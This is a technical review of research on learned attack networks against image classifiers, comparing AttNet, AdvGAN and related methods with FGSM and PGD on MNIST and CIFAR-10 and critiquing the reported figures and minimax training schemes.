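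They concluded from AttNet's success that learning-based attacks are a different class from gradient-based ones, but the experiment does not show how much of AttNet's lead requires learning. Unlike FGSM, AttNet learns from many images, but it also uses hundreds of times as many gradients and computes them at altered images instead of clean ones. Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack shares only the use of altered images, and it too did much better than FGSM on most of their hardened MNIST networks.

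Hamm and Mehra describe optimising each image separately as a more powerful attack than AttNet. They say they restricted the attacker to a network of fixed design because this makes the defender's problem easier to study.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Sampling error is small compared with the 47-point difference between AttNet's 49.8% and FGSM's 2.5% on Minimax-Grad. The formula Yadav and Bottou use gives margins of about 1 point for AttNet and 0.3 points for FGSM. It assumes that the images are independent, but they aren't quite, because Yadav and Bottou traced almost half of the test digits to just 48 writers. Even if the margins were several times as wide, they would still be much smaller than the difference.

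Variation between training runs is a bigger problem, because Hamm and Mehra give one figure for each combination and no error bars. The two versions of the paper provide a rough check at the budgets they share:

| Classifier | Attack | η = 0.3, earlier | η = 0.3, later | η = 0.4, earlier | η = 0.4, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv FGSM80 | FGSM, recomputed | 47.3% | 4.3% | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| Adv FGSM80 | AttNet | 89.9% | 88.7% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
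| Penalised classifier | FGSM, recomputed | 4.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Penalised classifier | AttNet | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.2% | 100.0% |

AttNet's errors differ by up to 10 points between the versions, and FGSM's error on Adv FGSM80 at η = 0.3 differs by 43 points. These are not exact repetitions, since training details may have changed, but they suggest that the precise figures depend a good deal on the run and that AttNet's lead of at least 40 points does not. A single AttNet run gives only a lower bound on what such networks can achieve, because an attacker could train several from different starting weights and keep the best.

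The experiment covers one classifier design and one attack network design. AttNet's advantage could be much smaller against a classifier with little masking, such as Tramèr and colleagues' architecture B with input dropout. A larger attack network, or one with convolutional layers, might do better than AttNet at η = 0.1, the only budget at which both hardened classifiers still got a fair share of the digits right.

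The most important gap is that Hamm and Mehra's tables include no error for PGD, or for any other attack that takes repeated gradient steps on each image, against Adv FGSM80 or Minimax-Grad. Such an attack could use as many gradients as AttNet's training without learning from other images, so it would help separate the two explanations for AttNet's success.

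## Controlled comparison: training the classifier against the attack network, and repeating the test on CIFAR-10

Neither Adv FGSM80 nor Minimax-Grad had trained on AttNet's images, so AttNet's success against them doesn't show whether a classifier can learn to resist it. Hamm and Mehra tested this by training more classifiers against AttNet. On MNIST, the best of these misclassified only 1% to 2% of digits under a new AttNet at the three smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained this way still misclassified about three-quarters of the photographs under FGSM.

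### Training both networks together

Let F(θ, v) be the average loss of a classifier with weights θ on the images that an attack network with weights v produces. Alternating training switches between AttNet's usual uphill steps and downhill steps for the classifier, with step size λ:

θ ← θ − λ · ∂F/∂θ

The classifier's update treats the attack network as fixed, although the attack network will change in response. Minimax-AttNet allows for one step of that response. With a step size of σ, the attack network's weights become v + σ · ∂F/∂v, which depends on θ. The chain-rule argument behind Minimax-Grad then gives a similar penalty, and the classifier minimises

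F(θ, v) + (γ/2) · ‖∂F/∂v‖²

The argument fits AttNet better than FGSM because AttNet's update does not take the sign of the gradient. However, the derivation sets γ equal to σ, whereas Hamm and Mehra used γ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001 for AttNet. These two values aren't directly comparable because the Adam optimiser rescales its steps, but the derivation still doesn't justify choosing γ = 1.

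The penalty could also fall because the classifier gives the attack network no useful gradient to learn from. The gradient ∂F/∂v is zero in that case, just as it is when the attack network has reached its maximum. The penalty may therefore encourage a form of gradient masking against attack networks.

### A minimax point that is not a saddle point

At a minimax point, the defender has made the choice that minimizes its loss against the attacker's best response. At a saddle point, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The two coincide if the loss is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's, but deep networks do not meet this condition.

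Hamm and Noh (2018), in *K-Beam Minimax*, give a game that has a minimax point and no saddle point. The defender picks a number u, the attacker picks a number v, and the defender's loss is

f(u, v) = −0.5u² + 2uv − v²

| | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| u = 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| u = 1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker's best response is always v = u, which makes the worst-case loss 0.5u², so the defender should choose u = 0. The point u = v = 0 is not a saddle point, because if v stayed at 0, the defender could lower the loss to −0.5 by moving to u = 1. That move would be a mistake, because the attacker would respond with v = 1 and raise the loss to 0.5.

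Alternating training can make this mistake. At u = 1 and v = 0, the slope of the loss in u is −1, so the defender raises u and the worst-case loss goes up. The slope in v is 2(u − v), so with γ = 0.5 the penalty equals (u − v)². Adding it to the loss gives

−0.5u² + 2uv − v² + (u − v)² = 0.5u²

This equals the worst-case loss for every v, so the penalised defender moves towards zero. The penalty works perfectly here because one attacker step of size 0.5 reaches the best response, whereas an attack network needs thousands of steps.

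Hamm and Mehra describe alternating training as a search for saddle points, but it can also reach the minimax point in this game. If both sides take small steps of equal size, u and v spiral towards zero. If the attacker's steps are less than half the size of the defender's, u and v move away from zero. Alternating training may therefore work better if the attack network learns quickly compared with the classifier.

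Another problem arises when the attacker's best response changes abruptly. A classifier may become resistant to one pattern while a very different one still works, and an attack network that changes gradually can't jump from the first to the second. Hamm and Noh tried alternating training on six simple loss surfaces and found that it missed the minimax point on four. Keeping several candidate attacks at once found the minimax point on all four. They did not test this on adversarial examples.

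### Results on MNIST

Hamm and Mehra froze each trained classifier and then trained a new AttNet against it. Minimax-AttNet's error was 1.0% at η = 0.1 and 0.2, 1.8% at η = 0.3 and 36.4% at η = 0.4. Minimax-Grad's error had been at least 49.8%. At η = 0.4, alternating training had a much higher error than Minimax-AttNet, at 89.7%, which is another value that a constant output would produce.

The earlier version of the paper compares the two methods at larger budgets:

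| Classifier | Attack | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-AttNet | New AttNet | 2.0% | 55.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Alternating | New AttNet | 10.4% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Minimax-AttNet | FGSM | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.2% | 29.9% |
| Alternating | FGSM | 24.4% | 50.3% | 28.9% | 15.7% |

At η = 0.4, the penalised classifier's error under AttNet was 53 points lower in the later version and 32 points lower in the earlier one. Differences this large in both versions are probably not due to chance. Hamm and Mehra take them as a sign that the two methods reach different kinds of solution, but the penalty may just have made training more stable.

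Both methods failed at η = 0.5 and above. People can still read the digits at these budgets, so the failure probably comes from the training rather than the task.

### Do network attacks include gradient attacks?

Hamm and Mehra conclude that network attacks "partially subsume" gradient attacks, based on how each defence handled the attack it had not trained on. Minimax-AttNet's error under FGSM was only 5.8% to 11.6%, while Minimax-Grad did far worse under AttNet.

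The same figures also count against the claim. At η = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, FGSM caused an error of at least 5.8% on Minimax-AttNet, while the new AttNet caused at most 1.8%. FGSM therefore found adversarial examples that AttNet missed, either because AttNet could not produce those perturbations or because its training failed to find them. Like the FGSM-trained classifiers, though to a lesser degree, Minimax-AttNet was more vulnerable than its error under the attack it trained on suggested.

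A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that AttNet was the stronger attack on most MNIST classifiers, and training against a stronger attack tends to protect against a weaker one. This explanation doesn't assume that either kind of attack includes the other. A large enough network could in principle reproduce FGSM, since it can approximate the operations used to compute a gradient. But it would need to contain something like a working copy of the classifier, and AttNet is probably too small for that.

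### The test on CIFAR-10

Hamm and Mehra repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional classifier that got about 22% of clean photographs wrong. They rescaled each photograph by its own contrast, so η does not equal 2ε here. They subtracted the photograph's mean, divided by the standard deviation of its pixels, clipped the result at two standard deviations and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. If s is the standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 1, then

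ε = 2 · s · η

For a photograph with s = 0.25, a budget of η = 0.05 allows a change of about 6 grey levels, and η = 0.08 allows about 10. For a faint photograph with s = 0.1, the same budgets allow only about 3 and 4.

AttNet no longer won every comparison. Adv FGSM40, a classifier after 40 rounds of FGSM and retraining, had these errors:

| Attack on Adv FGSM40 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
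| FGSM | 58.8% | 33.8% |
| AttNet | 45.4% | 79.7% |

FGSM was stronger at the smaller budget and AttNet at the larger one. Gradient masking could explain the change, since the classifier's error under FGSM fell as the budget grew, while its error under AttNet rose. If the gradient is reliable, FGSM benefits from computing a new one for every photograph. But each budget has its own classifier, and on MNIST the error varied considerably from round to round, so results from two budgets are weak evidence.

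The classifiers trained against AttNet did badly under FGSM, with error rates of 73.1% to 77.5%. The earlier version of the paper shows the same failure at larger budgets, about 13 to 51 grey levels for a photograph with s = 0.25.

| Classifier | Attack | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | FGSM | 97.6% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| No defence | AttNet | 74.0% | 90.5% | 88.8% | 99.9% |
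| Adv FGSM80 | FGSM | 8.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.4% |
| Adv FGSM80 | AttNet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Minimax-AttNet | FGSM | 96.7% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| Minimax-AttNet | AttNet | 27.6% | 41.8% | 87.5% | 99.4% |
| Alternating | FGSM | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| Alternating | AttNet | 26.4% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100.0% |

At η = 0.1, training against AttNet reduced the error under AttNet to 27.6%, close to the error on clean photographs, but left the error under FGSM at 96.7%, almost the same as for the undefended classifier. Adv FGSM80, which was trained against FGSM, had an error of 8.6% under FGSM and 100.0% under AttNet. These CIFAR-10 results give no sign that training against network attacks also protects against gradient attacks. The penalty made a clear difference only at η = 0.2.

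Some of the FGSM figures in the earlier version are unreliable. For the undefended classifier, another table gives 82.5% at η = 0.2 and 86.9% at η = 0.3, which would put AttNet slightly ahead at both values. The errors for FGSM2 and for the attack recomputed on Adv FGSM1 should match, but at η = 0.1 they are 68.0% and 24.5%. The 97.6% figure for the undefended classifier at η = 0.1 is the same throughout, so FGSM's lead over AttNet there looks reliable.

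### Label leaking on CIFAR-10

At η = 0.1 in the earlier version, Adv FGSM80 misclassified 22.8% of clean photographs but only 8.6% of FGSM images, so the attack corrected its answers on at least 14 of every 100 photographs. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same sign of label leaking on ImageNet. Hamm and Mehra knew of the problem but, for simplicity, used the correct labels to compute FGSM.

AttNet's 91-point lead over FGSM on this classifier is therefore probably exaggerated. Using the predicted class in FGSM instead would make the comparison fairer. AttNet's result still stands, because it stayed within the budget and fooled the classifier on essentially every photograph. There is no sign of this problem in the later version's errors on Adv FGSM40, where both FGSM figures are above the undefended classifier's clean error.

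### Why AttNet lost ground

Hamm and Mehra suggest that attack networks are harder to train on more complex images. AttNet did miss many vulnerable photographs when attacking the undefended classifier. At η = 0.1, the classifier's error was 97.6% under FGSM, so at least that share of the photographs was vulnerable, but its error under AttNet was only 74.0%.

However, the complexity of the images can't be the whole explanation, because AttNet raised Adv FGSM80's error to 100.0% when only the classifier changed and the photographs, budget and network design stayed the same. Adv FGSM80 may have had the same weakness on many photographs, so a few patterns were enough to fool it. On the undefended classifier, the most damaging change may have depended more on the individual photograph, and a small fully connected network is poorly suited to finding it.

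AttNet's design supports this account. Its last hidden layer has 300 units, and its output layer combines 300 fixed patterns, one for each unit, before any limit on the size of the change applies. A full-size CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), about four times as many as an MNIST digit, so the same number of patterns covers a much smaller share of the possible changes. AttNet also has no convolutional layers, so if it learns to disturb an edge in one corner, it has to learn to do so separately at every other position.

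A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If training is the problem, more steps or several random starts should help the existing network. If the design is the problem, those changes would do little, and a wider or convolutional network would do better. Measuring AttNet's error on its training photographs would also help, since a network that fools the classifier on those photographs but not on test photographs has memorised its perturbations.

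A limited attack network is also a poor choice for training a classifier, because the classifier only has to resist the changes that the network can produce. This would explain how Minimax-AttNet could resist AttNet but get almost no protection against FGSM.

### Training against the worst of several attacks

Hamm and Mehra propose training against several attacks at once. Let F₁ to Fₘ be the classifier's average losses under m fixed attacks, such as FGSM and its many-step version. With one attack network added, the defender seeks

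min over θ of max { F₁(θ), …, Fₘ(θ), max over v of F(θ, v) }

They left this for future work because it would take a lot of computation. The formula also picks one attack for the whole dataset. If FGSM fooled a classifier on only half of the images and AttNet fooled it on only the other half, each attack alone would cause a 50% error rate, but an attacker who chose an attack for each image would reach 100%.

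Later researchers usually make the stricter choice and score image by image, using union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under all of the attacks. But they have mostly combined different limits on the perturbation instead of different attacks within one limit. Besides the per-pixel limit, written ℓ∞, the common ones are ℓ₂, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, and ℓ₁, which limits the sum of the absolute changes and so lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal.

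Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks on whichever attack produced the highest loss for each image. On CIFAR-10, the union accuracy for ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ was 61.1%. Networks trained against only one of these attack types reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ₁, so the best union accuracy one could expect from a single network was 66.2%.

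They also proved that some conflict between the limits is unavoidable in a simple model of the data. In the model, one strong feature usually matches the label, and many weak features each carry a little information about it. An ℓ₁ attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong feature, while an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak ones slightly. At suitable budgets, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

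On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks together gave a union accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. The network learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. Most pixels in a digit are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push them over the threshold. An ℓ₂ or ℓ₁ attacker can push a few pixels well past it, but gradient attacks don't find this change because the gradient is zero below the threshold. Tramèr and Boneh exposed the weakness with attacks that use no gradients. Training against many-step attacks can therefore produce masking too. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found masked gradients on MNIST, both when training on the worst attack and when averaging over all of them.

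Union accuracy is still low on harder datasets. *RAMP* (2024) reports 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet for ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ together. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to the same training framework, and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each image to specialised parts of a network, reaches 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset), compared with 15.9% and 37.5% for the best earlier methods it lists. The papers use different budgets and networks, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

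Training against many attacks still takes a lot of computation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained against 21 kinds of change, including fog, blur and JPEG compression as well as the three limits. Computing every attack at each step took about 47,800 seconds. Their method, which picks one attack at a time and favours those that have recently helped most, took about 2,400 seconds. Its average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 51.8%, almost the same as the 52.1% of the best slow method. These are weighted averages over the attacks, so accuracy under the worst attack for each image would be lower.

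A model's worst-case performance can be far below its average. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each) and found that none did better than random guessing in the worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, still ranks worst-case performance across several attacks as the field's most important gap.

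## Attack networks built by other groups

A single research group reported AttNet's success against FGSM-hardened classifiers. Three other groups trained attack networks on MNIST in 2017 and 2018. Each group fooled undefended classifiers on most digits, but none reported training its network against an FGSM-hardened classifier. The closest evidence from another group is from 2020, when an attack network with no access to its targets raised the error rates of four MNIST classifiers hardened with one-step attacks to between 50% and 87%.

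### Three loss functions

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate network for each target digit. The network for 7, for example, learns to alter any image so that the classifier outputs "7". Training minimises

β · d(x′, x) + d(f(x′), r)

Here x′ is the altered image, f(x′) is the classifier's list of probabilities for it, r is the list the attacker wants, and d is a loss based on Euclidean distance. The weight β sets how strongly the loss penalises changes to the image.

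To compute r, the attacker takes the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, raises the target class's probability to 1.5 times the largest one, and rescales them all to add up to one. Suppose the classifier gives a clean 3 the probabilities 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7". If the target is 7, its probability is raised to 1.05, and rescaling gives 0.36 for "3", 0.10 for "8" and 0.54 for "7". The other classes keep their order, which should allow a smaller change to the image.

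Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, call their version an attack learning network. Its loss is

α · ‖x′ − x‖₂ − ‖e − p(x′)‖₁

where p(x′) is the list of probabilities, e is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the second term adds up the absolute differences between them. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of q, the other probabilities add up to 1 − q, so the second term equals 2(1 − q). Minimising the loss therefore lowers the probability of the correct class while keeping the image close to the original.

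AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator G produces a perturbation, and its loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- L_adv is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, or zero if the target class is already ahead.
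- L_GAN falls as the altered images become harder for the discriminator to tell from clean ones.
- L_hinge is the amount by which the Euclidean length of the perturbation exceeds a chosen limit c, or zero if it is shorter.

Like AttNet, all three designs need the classifier's weights only during training, a setting Xiao and colleagues call "semi-whitebox". Only AdvGAN also had a fixed per-pixel limit, ε = 0.3 on MNIST. The other two only penalised large changes, so a single pixel could change by more than the largest budget in Hamm and Mehra's experiments.

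### Results on undefended MNIST classifiers

The table gives results on test digits. An attack succeeds if the classifier outputs the target digit or, for the untargeted attack, any wrong digit.

| Attack network | Limit on the change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Transformation Networks, strongest penalty | Penalty only | 62–69% |
| Adversarial Transformation Networks, weakest penalty | Penalty only | 89–96% |
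| Attack learning network, untargeted | Penalty only | 98.4% |
| AdvGAN | ε = 0.3 | 98.3% |

Baluja and Fischer tried three network designs. The simplest, with only fully connected layers, had the highest success rate at every penalty strength. AttNet has a similar design, so its lack of convolutional layers may not have hurt it much on MNIST. Weakening the penalty raised the success rate but made the altered digits look less like the originals.

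Nguyen and colleagues also built a targeted version, which computes an attack for each wrong digit and keeps the one that changes the image least. It caused an error of 100.0%, compared with 98.4% for the untargeted network. Choosing among attacks this way might also have raised AttNet's errors, which were near 90%. On CIFAR-10, the targeted version did slightly worse than the untargeted one, with an error of 91.8% compared with 93.8%.

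The losses may also help explain why none of these networks stopped near 90%. Unlike AttNet's cross-entropy, they cap what the attack can gain from each image. The attack learning network can gain at most 2 per image, and AdvGAN gains nothing more from L_adv once the target class is ahead. That leaves more of the gradient for the remaining images. The classifiers and perturbation limits also differed, so this comparison supports the explanation only weakly.

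Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with FGSM is unreliable. They give the average Euclidean distance between clean and altered digits as 4.43 for their untargeted network and 14.99 for FGSM, and conclude that FGSM distorts the images more. But their stated FGSM budget of 0.03 per pixel limits the distance over 784 pixels to 0.03 × √784, or 0.84. A distance of 14.99 would require an average change of more than half the brightness range. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow search run separately on each image, reached an error of 99.97% with a distance of 1.51, much smaller than the learned network's 4.43.

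### How much the training matters

When Xiao and colleagues removed the discriminator term from AdvGAN's loss, the attack's success rate fell from 98.3% to 91.1%. When they also replaced the hinge with a penalty on perturbations of any length, which makes the loss resemble Baluja and Fischer's, the rate fell to 86.2%. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 in all three cases.

Surprisingly, the discriminator helped, even though it pushes the images to look realistic, which has nothing to do with fooling the classifier. An attacker who could optimise perfectly would gain nothing from the extra term. The discriminator probably made training easier, perhaps by steering the generator away from poor local solutions. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, but changing only the loss made a 12-point difference, which suggests that the failure of a single attack network is weak evidence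 of robustness.

AdvGAN is also fast once trained. It altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. These times exclude training the generator. If training took ten minutes, for example, an attacker would have to alter at least 10 million images before AdvGAN was faster overall than FGSM.

Baluja and Fischer's experiments on ImageNet show that an attack network may need to learn very little. One of their networks, trained to make a classifier output "soccer ball", added nearly the same faint image of a ball to every photograph. A fixed pattern like this could account for some of AttNet's results. Other designs changed each photograph differently, for instance by darkening lines on a runway or adding orange dots to a dog's face.

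### Transfer, and AdvGAN's results on hardened classifiers

An attack network learns the weaknesses of the classifier it trains on, which other classifiers may not share. Baluja and Fischer took images that fooled one MNIST classifier 82.5% of the time and tried them on four other undefended classifiers, where they succeeded 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. The rate was only 15.7% on a classifier with the same design and training data but different starting weights.

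Training one attack network against three classifiers at once raised its success rate on the two classifiers left out of training to about 35–38% on one and 64–70% on the other, depending on the penalty. Both rates were still lower than those on the three training classifiers. A fair test of a hardened classifier therefore requires an attack network trained against that classifier.

AdvGAN's best-known results on hardened classifiers come from transfer attacks, not from such a test. Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know about the defence. They trained the generator on the undefended version of each classifier, then used its images to attack hardened versions of the same design. They label the results "semi-whitebox", but the attacker had only the undefended version's weights. The table gives the range of success rates over three MNIST designs.

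| Training of the target classifier | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| On FGSM images | 2.7–6.0% | 3.0–4.6% | 7.2–18.7% |
| On one-step images from several networks | 1.6–2.7% | 2.2–4.2% | 5.8–13.5% |
| On many-step images | 1.6–9.0% | 1.9–3.0% | 5.6–12.6% |

AdvGAN had the highest rate in eight of the nine cases, so its images transferred somewhat better than those of the other attacks. The low rates do not contradict Hamm and Mehra's finding or show that the classifiers are robust, because no attack in the table was fitted to a hardened classifier.

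Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers without access to their weights. They trained a copy of the target on its outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. Updating the copy on the generator's latest images raised the success rate against undefended MNIST classifiers from 31–87% to at least 90%. For one classifier design, they also tested the resulting images on hardened versions, where 10.3% to 12.2% succeeded. Images from a generator trained against the undefended classifier itself had succeeded only 5.8% to 7.2% of the time, so knowing the exact undefended weights evidently helped little against the hardened versions.

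In the paper's one direct test on a hardened MNIST classifier, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93%. The classifier was the PGD-trained model that Mądry and colleagues published as a challenge. It was trained against many-step attacks, so the result does not show how well AdvGAN works against classifiers trained with FGSM.

Nguyen and colleagues hardened an MNIST classifier over several rounds but did not run their attack learning network on the hardened versions. They placed a second network in front of the classifier to clean the images, and in each round they retrained this cleaning network on FGSM images from all the rounds so far. After one round, accuracy was 88.5% on the old FGSM images but only about 14% when they recomputed the attack. After five rounds, accuracy under recomputed FGSM was 56.6%. Hamm and Mehra also found that resistance to new images developed more slowly than resistance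 to old ones, so that part of their result holds with a different defence.

### An attack on a whole class of classifiers

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, trained an attack network to fool classifiers that the attacker has never had access to. The attacker knows only the general kind of classifier and has similar training data. The generator g plays against a classifier f of the attacker's own, and the two solve

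max over g of min over f of the average of L(f, g(x, y, z), y)

where z is a random input. This reverses the order of moves in Mądry and colleagues' version of the problem, so the attacker commits first and the classifier may adapt. If the best generator achieves a value of V, every classifier in the class has an average loss of at least V on its images, even after training on them. AttNet has no such guarantee because it trains against one frozen classifier.

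The random input matters because a classifier can learn to resist a predictable attack. Suppose a classifier has two weaknesses and training can remove only one. An attacker who always exploits the first will fail once training removes it. If the attacker instead chooses between the two at random for each image, the attack succeeds half the time, whichever weakness training removes.

Bose and colleagues proved that the order of moves makes no difference if the loss and the class of classifiers are convex and the generator can produce any permitted distribution of images. The class is convex if it contains every possible classifier, or all linear classifiers on fixed features. Deep networks of a fixed design do not form a convex class, so the proof does not cover them, though it can still serve as a guide.

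For logistic regression the solution is simple. With labels y of +1 and −1 and the most robust weights w*, the best generator is

g(x, y) = x − y · ε · sign(w*)

provided that no weight is zero. This is exactly FGSM computed on the most robust classifier. It adds one fixed pattern to every image of the first class and the opposite pattern to every image of the second. A learned attack therefore has no advantage over FGSM in the linear case, and any advantage on deep networks must come from their nonlinearity.

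Bose and colleagues attacked five hardened MNIST classifiers with ε = 0.3. Four had been trained on one-step adversarial images with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble method, which uses other, fixed networks to generate some of the images. The fifth was the public PGD-trained classifier. The table compares the attack network with the best of three gradient-based transfer attacks.

| Target classifier | Error: best gradient attack | Error: attack network |
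|---|---|---|
| A, one-step training | 43.4% | 65.0% |
| B, one-step training | 22.8% | 50.0% |
| C, one-step training | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| D, one-step training | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| PGD training | 3.1% | 5.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack network caused error rates of 41% to 52% on four classifiers with one-step ensemble training. These rates are in the same range as most of AttNet's, although this attacker never had the targets' weights. They are good evidence from another group that a classifier can resist one-step attacks and remain vulnerable to an attack network. A PGD-trained classifier was much harder to fool, at least without access to its weights. It got 21.6% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 12.9% of clean images.

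The results also suggest that an attack doesn't have to be learned to succeed. On C and D, many-step gradient attacks came within 7 points of the attack network. On A and B they were 22 and 27 points behind, but part of that gap may be because they were computed on ordinary classifiers, while the attack network trained against a classifier that was learning to resist attacks. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 models and found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transfer better than those computed on standard ones. A fairer comparison would compute the gradient attacks on a hardened classifier.

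*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models transfer attacks as a third kind of game, in which neither side can respond to the other's choice.

### Classifiers trained against a learned attacker

Several groups used attack networks to harden classifiers. In *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, Lee, Han and Lee (2017) gave the generator the gradient Δ of the correct class's probability with respect to the clean image. The generator minimises

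F(x + G(Δ)) + c · ‖G(Δ)‖²

where F is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class and c sets the penalty on large perturbations. The classifier trains at the same time on an equal mixture of clean and altered images.

On undefended CIFAR classifiers, this generator was stronger than the fast gradient method when perturbations were small. Both attacks alter a test image using a single gradient, computed at the clean image, so the generator had learned a better way to use that gradient than taking its sign or rescaling it. Like AttNet, the generator needed many more gradients during training.

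Lee and colleagues reported that training against the generator made classifiers more robust than FGSM training did, but they tested this only with one-step attacks, which can miss gradient masking. Attacks transferred from another network did not reduce accuracy faster than direct attacks did, so one warning sign of masking was absent.

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used stronger tests and compared three attack networks on CIFAR-10. The first received only the image, and the second also received the gradient at the clean image. The third applied the second network twice and computed a new gradient in between, like two steps of PGD with a learned update. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at ε = 0.031, or about 8 grey levels. The last column is each classifier's accuracy under the kind of attack network it trained against.

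| Trained against | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Its own attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | Not given | None |
| Network given the image only | 94.5% | 0.01% | Not given | Not given |
| Network given one gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 47.7% | 49.7% |
| Network applied twice | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 52.7% |

Training against the image-only network gave no protection from PGD. Hamm and Mehra found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where classifiers trained against AttNet remained vulnerable to FGSM. Jiang and colleagues used a convolutional network, so the failure is not limited to AttNet's small fully connected design. They also found that the image-only network was unstable during training, and they attribute the better results of their other networks to the gradient input.

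In the last two rows, the learned attackers used only one or two gradients per image but reduced accuracy almost as much as 100-step PGD. They seem to have learned a shortcut to roughly the same result as a long search, rather than succeeding by optimising harder. However, the classifiers had trained against these same attackers, so the learned attacks may look weaker here than they would on other classifiers.

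As a defence, the method looks competitive with PGD training. Jiang and colleagues took the PGD result for CIFAR-10 from Mądry and colleagues' paper, but they trained their own PGD baseline for CIFAR-100. That baseline had 23.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and their method scored 5 to 7 points higher. Each training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 618 to 805 seconds with their method, compared with 1,311 for PGD training.

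They also checked for gradient masking. Trying 100,000 random changes on each test image reduced the one-gradient classifier's accuracy only from 85.8% to 82.7%, so random search did not reveal many attacks that PGD had missed. But a version trained with a smaller attack network was 53.0% accurate under 20-step PGD and 42.7% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so PGD alone overstated its robustness by at least 10 points.

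*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes a later defence that trains on generated perturbations. It gives a different reason for using a generator, namely that many-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity.

### Generator and diffusion attacks since 2025

Much of the recent work concerns transfer attacks on larger photographs. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) sort more than a hundred such attacks into six groups, including one for trained generators. They tested the attacks under the same settings and found that some did not beat established baselines, which suggests that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

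Their results for gradient attacks show that a transfer test may reveal little about an adversarially trained classifier. They computed the attacks on an undefended network at ε = 16/255, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM caused an error of 49.2% on that network, and its ten-step version caused 99.6%. On an adversarially trained classifier, the errors were 40.0% and 39.7%, and one of the strongest transfer methods reached only 49.7%. These errors include any photographs that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. A trained generator could do no better than FGSM in such a test but far more damage if it were trained against the hardened classifier.

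Other recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *NatADiff* (2025) steers this process towards images that a classifier gets wrong. Its images transferred to adversarially trained ResNet and Inception classifiers, and the paper concludes that adversarial training gave no meaningful robustness against them. But NatADiff does not have to stay within a perturbation budget, and adversarial training protects only against changes within the budget used in training. The result therefore shows a limit of the defence, but does not show that it fails against the changes it is designed to resist.

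*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also generates whole images, including handwritten digits. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to search the inputs of a GAN for ones that produce images the classifier gets wrong. The learning is separate from the attack, because the GAN has learned what digits look like and the search finds the classifier's weaknesses.

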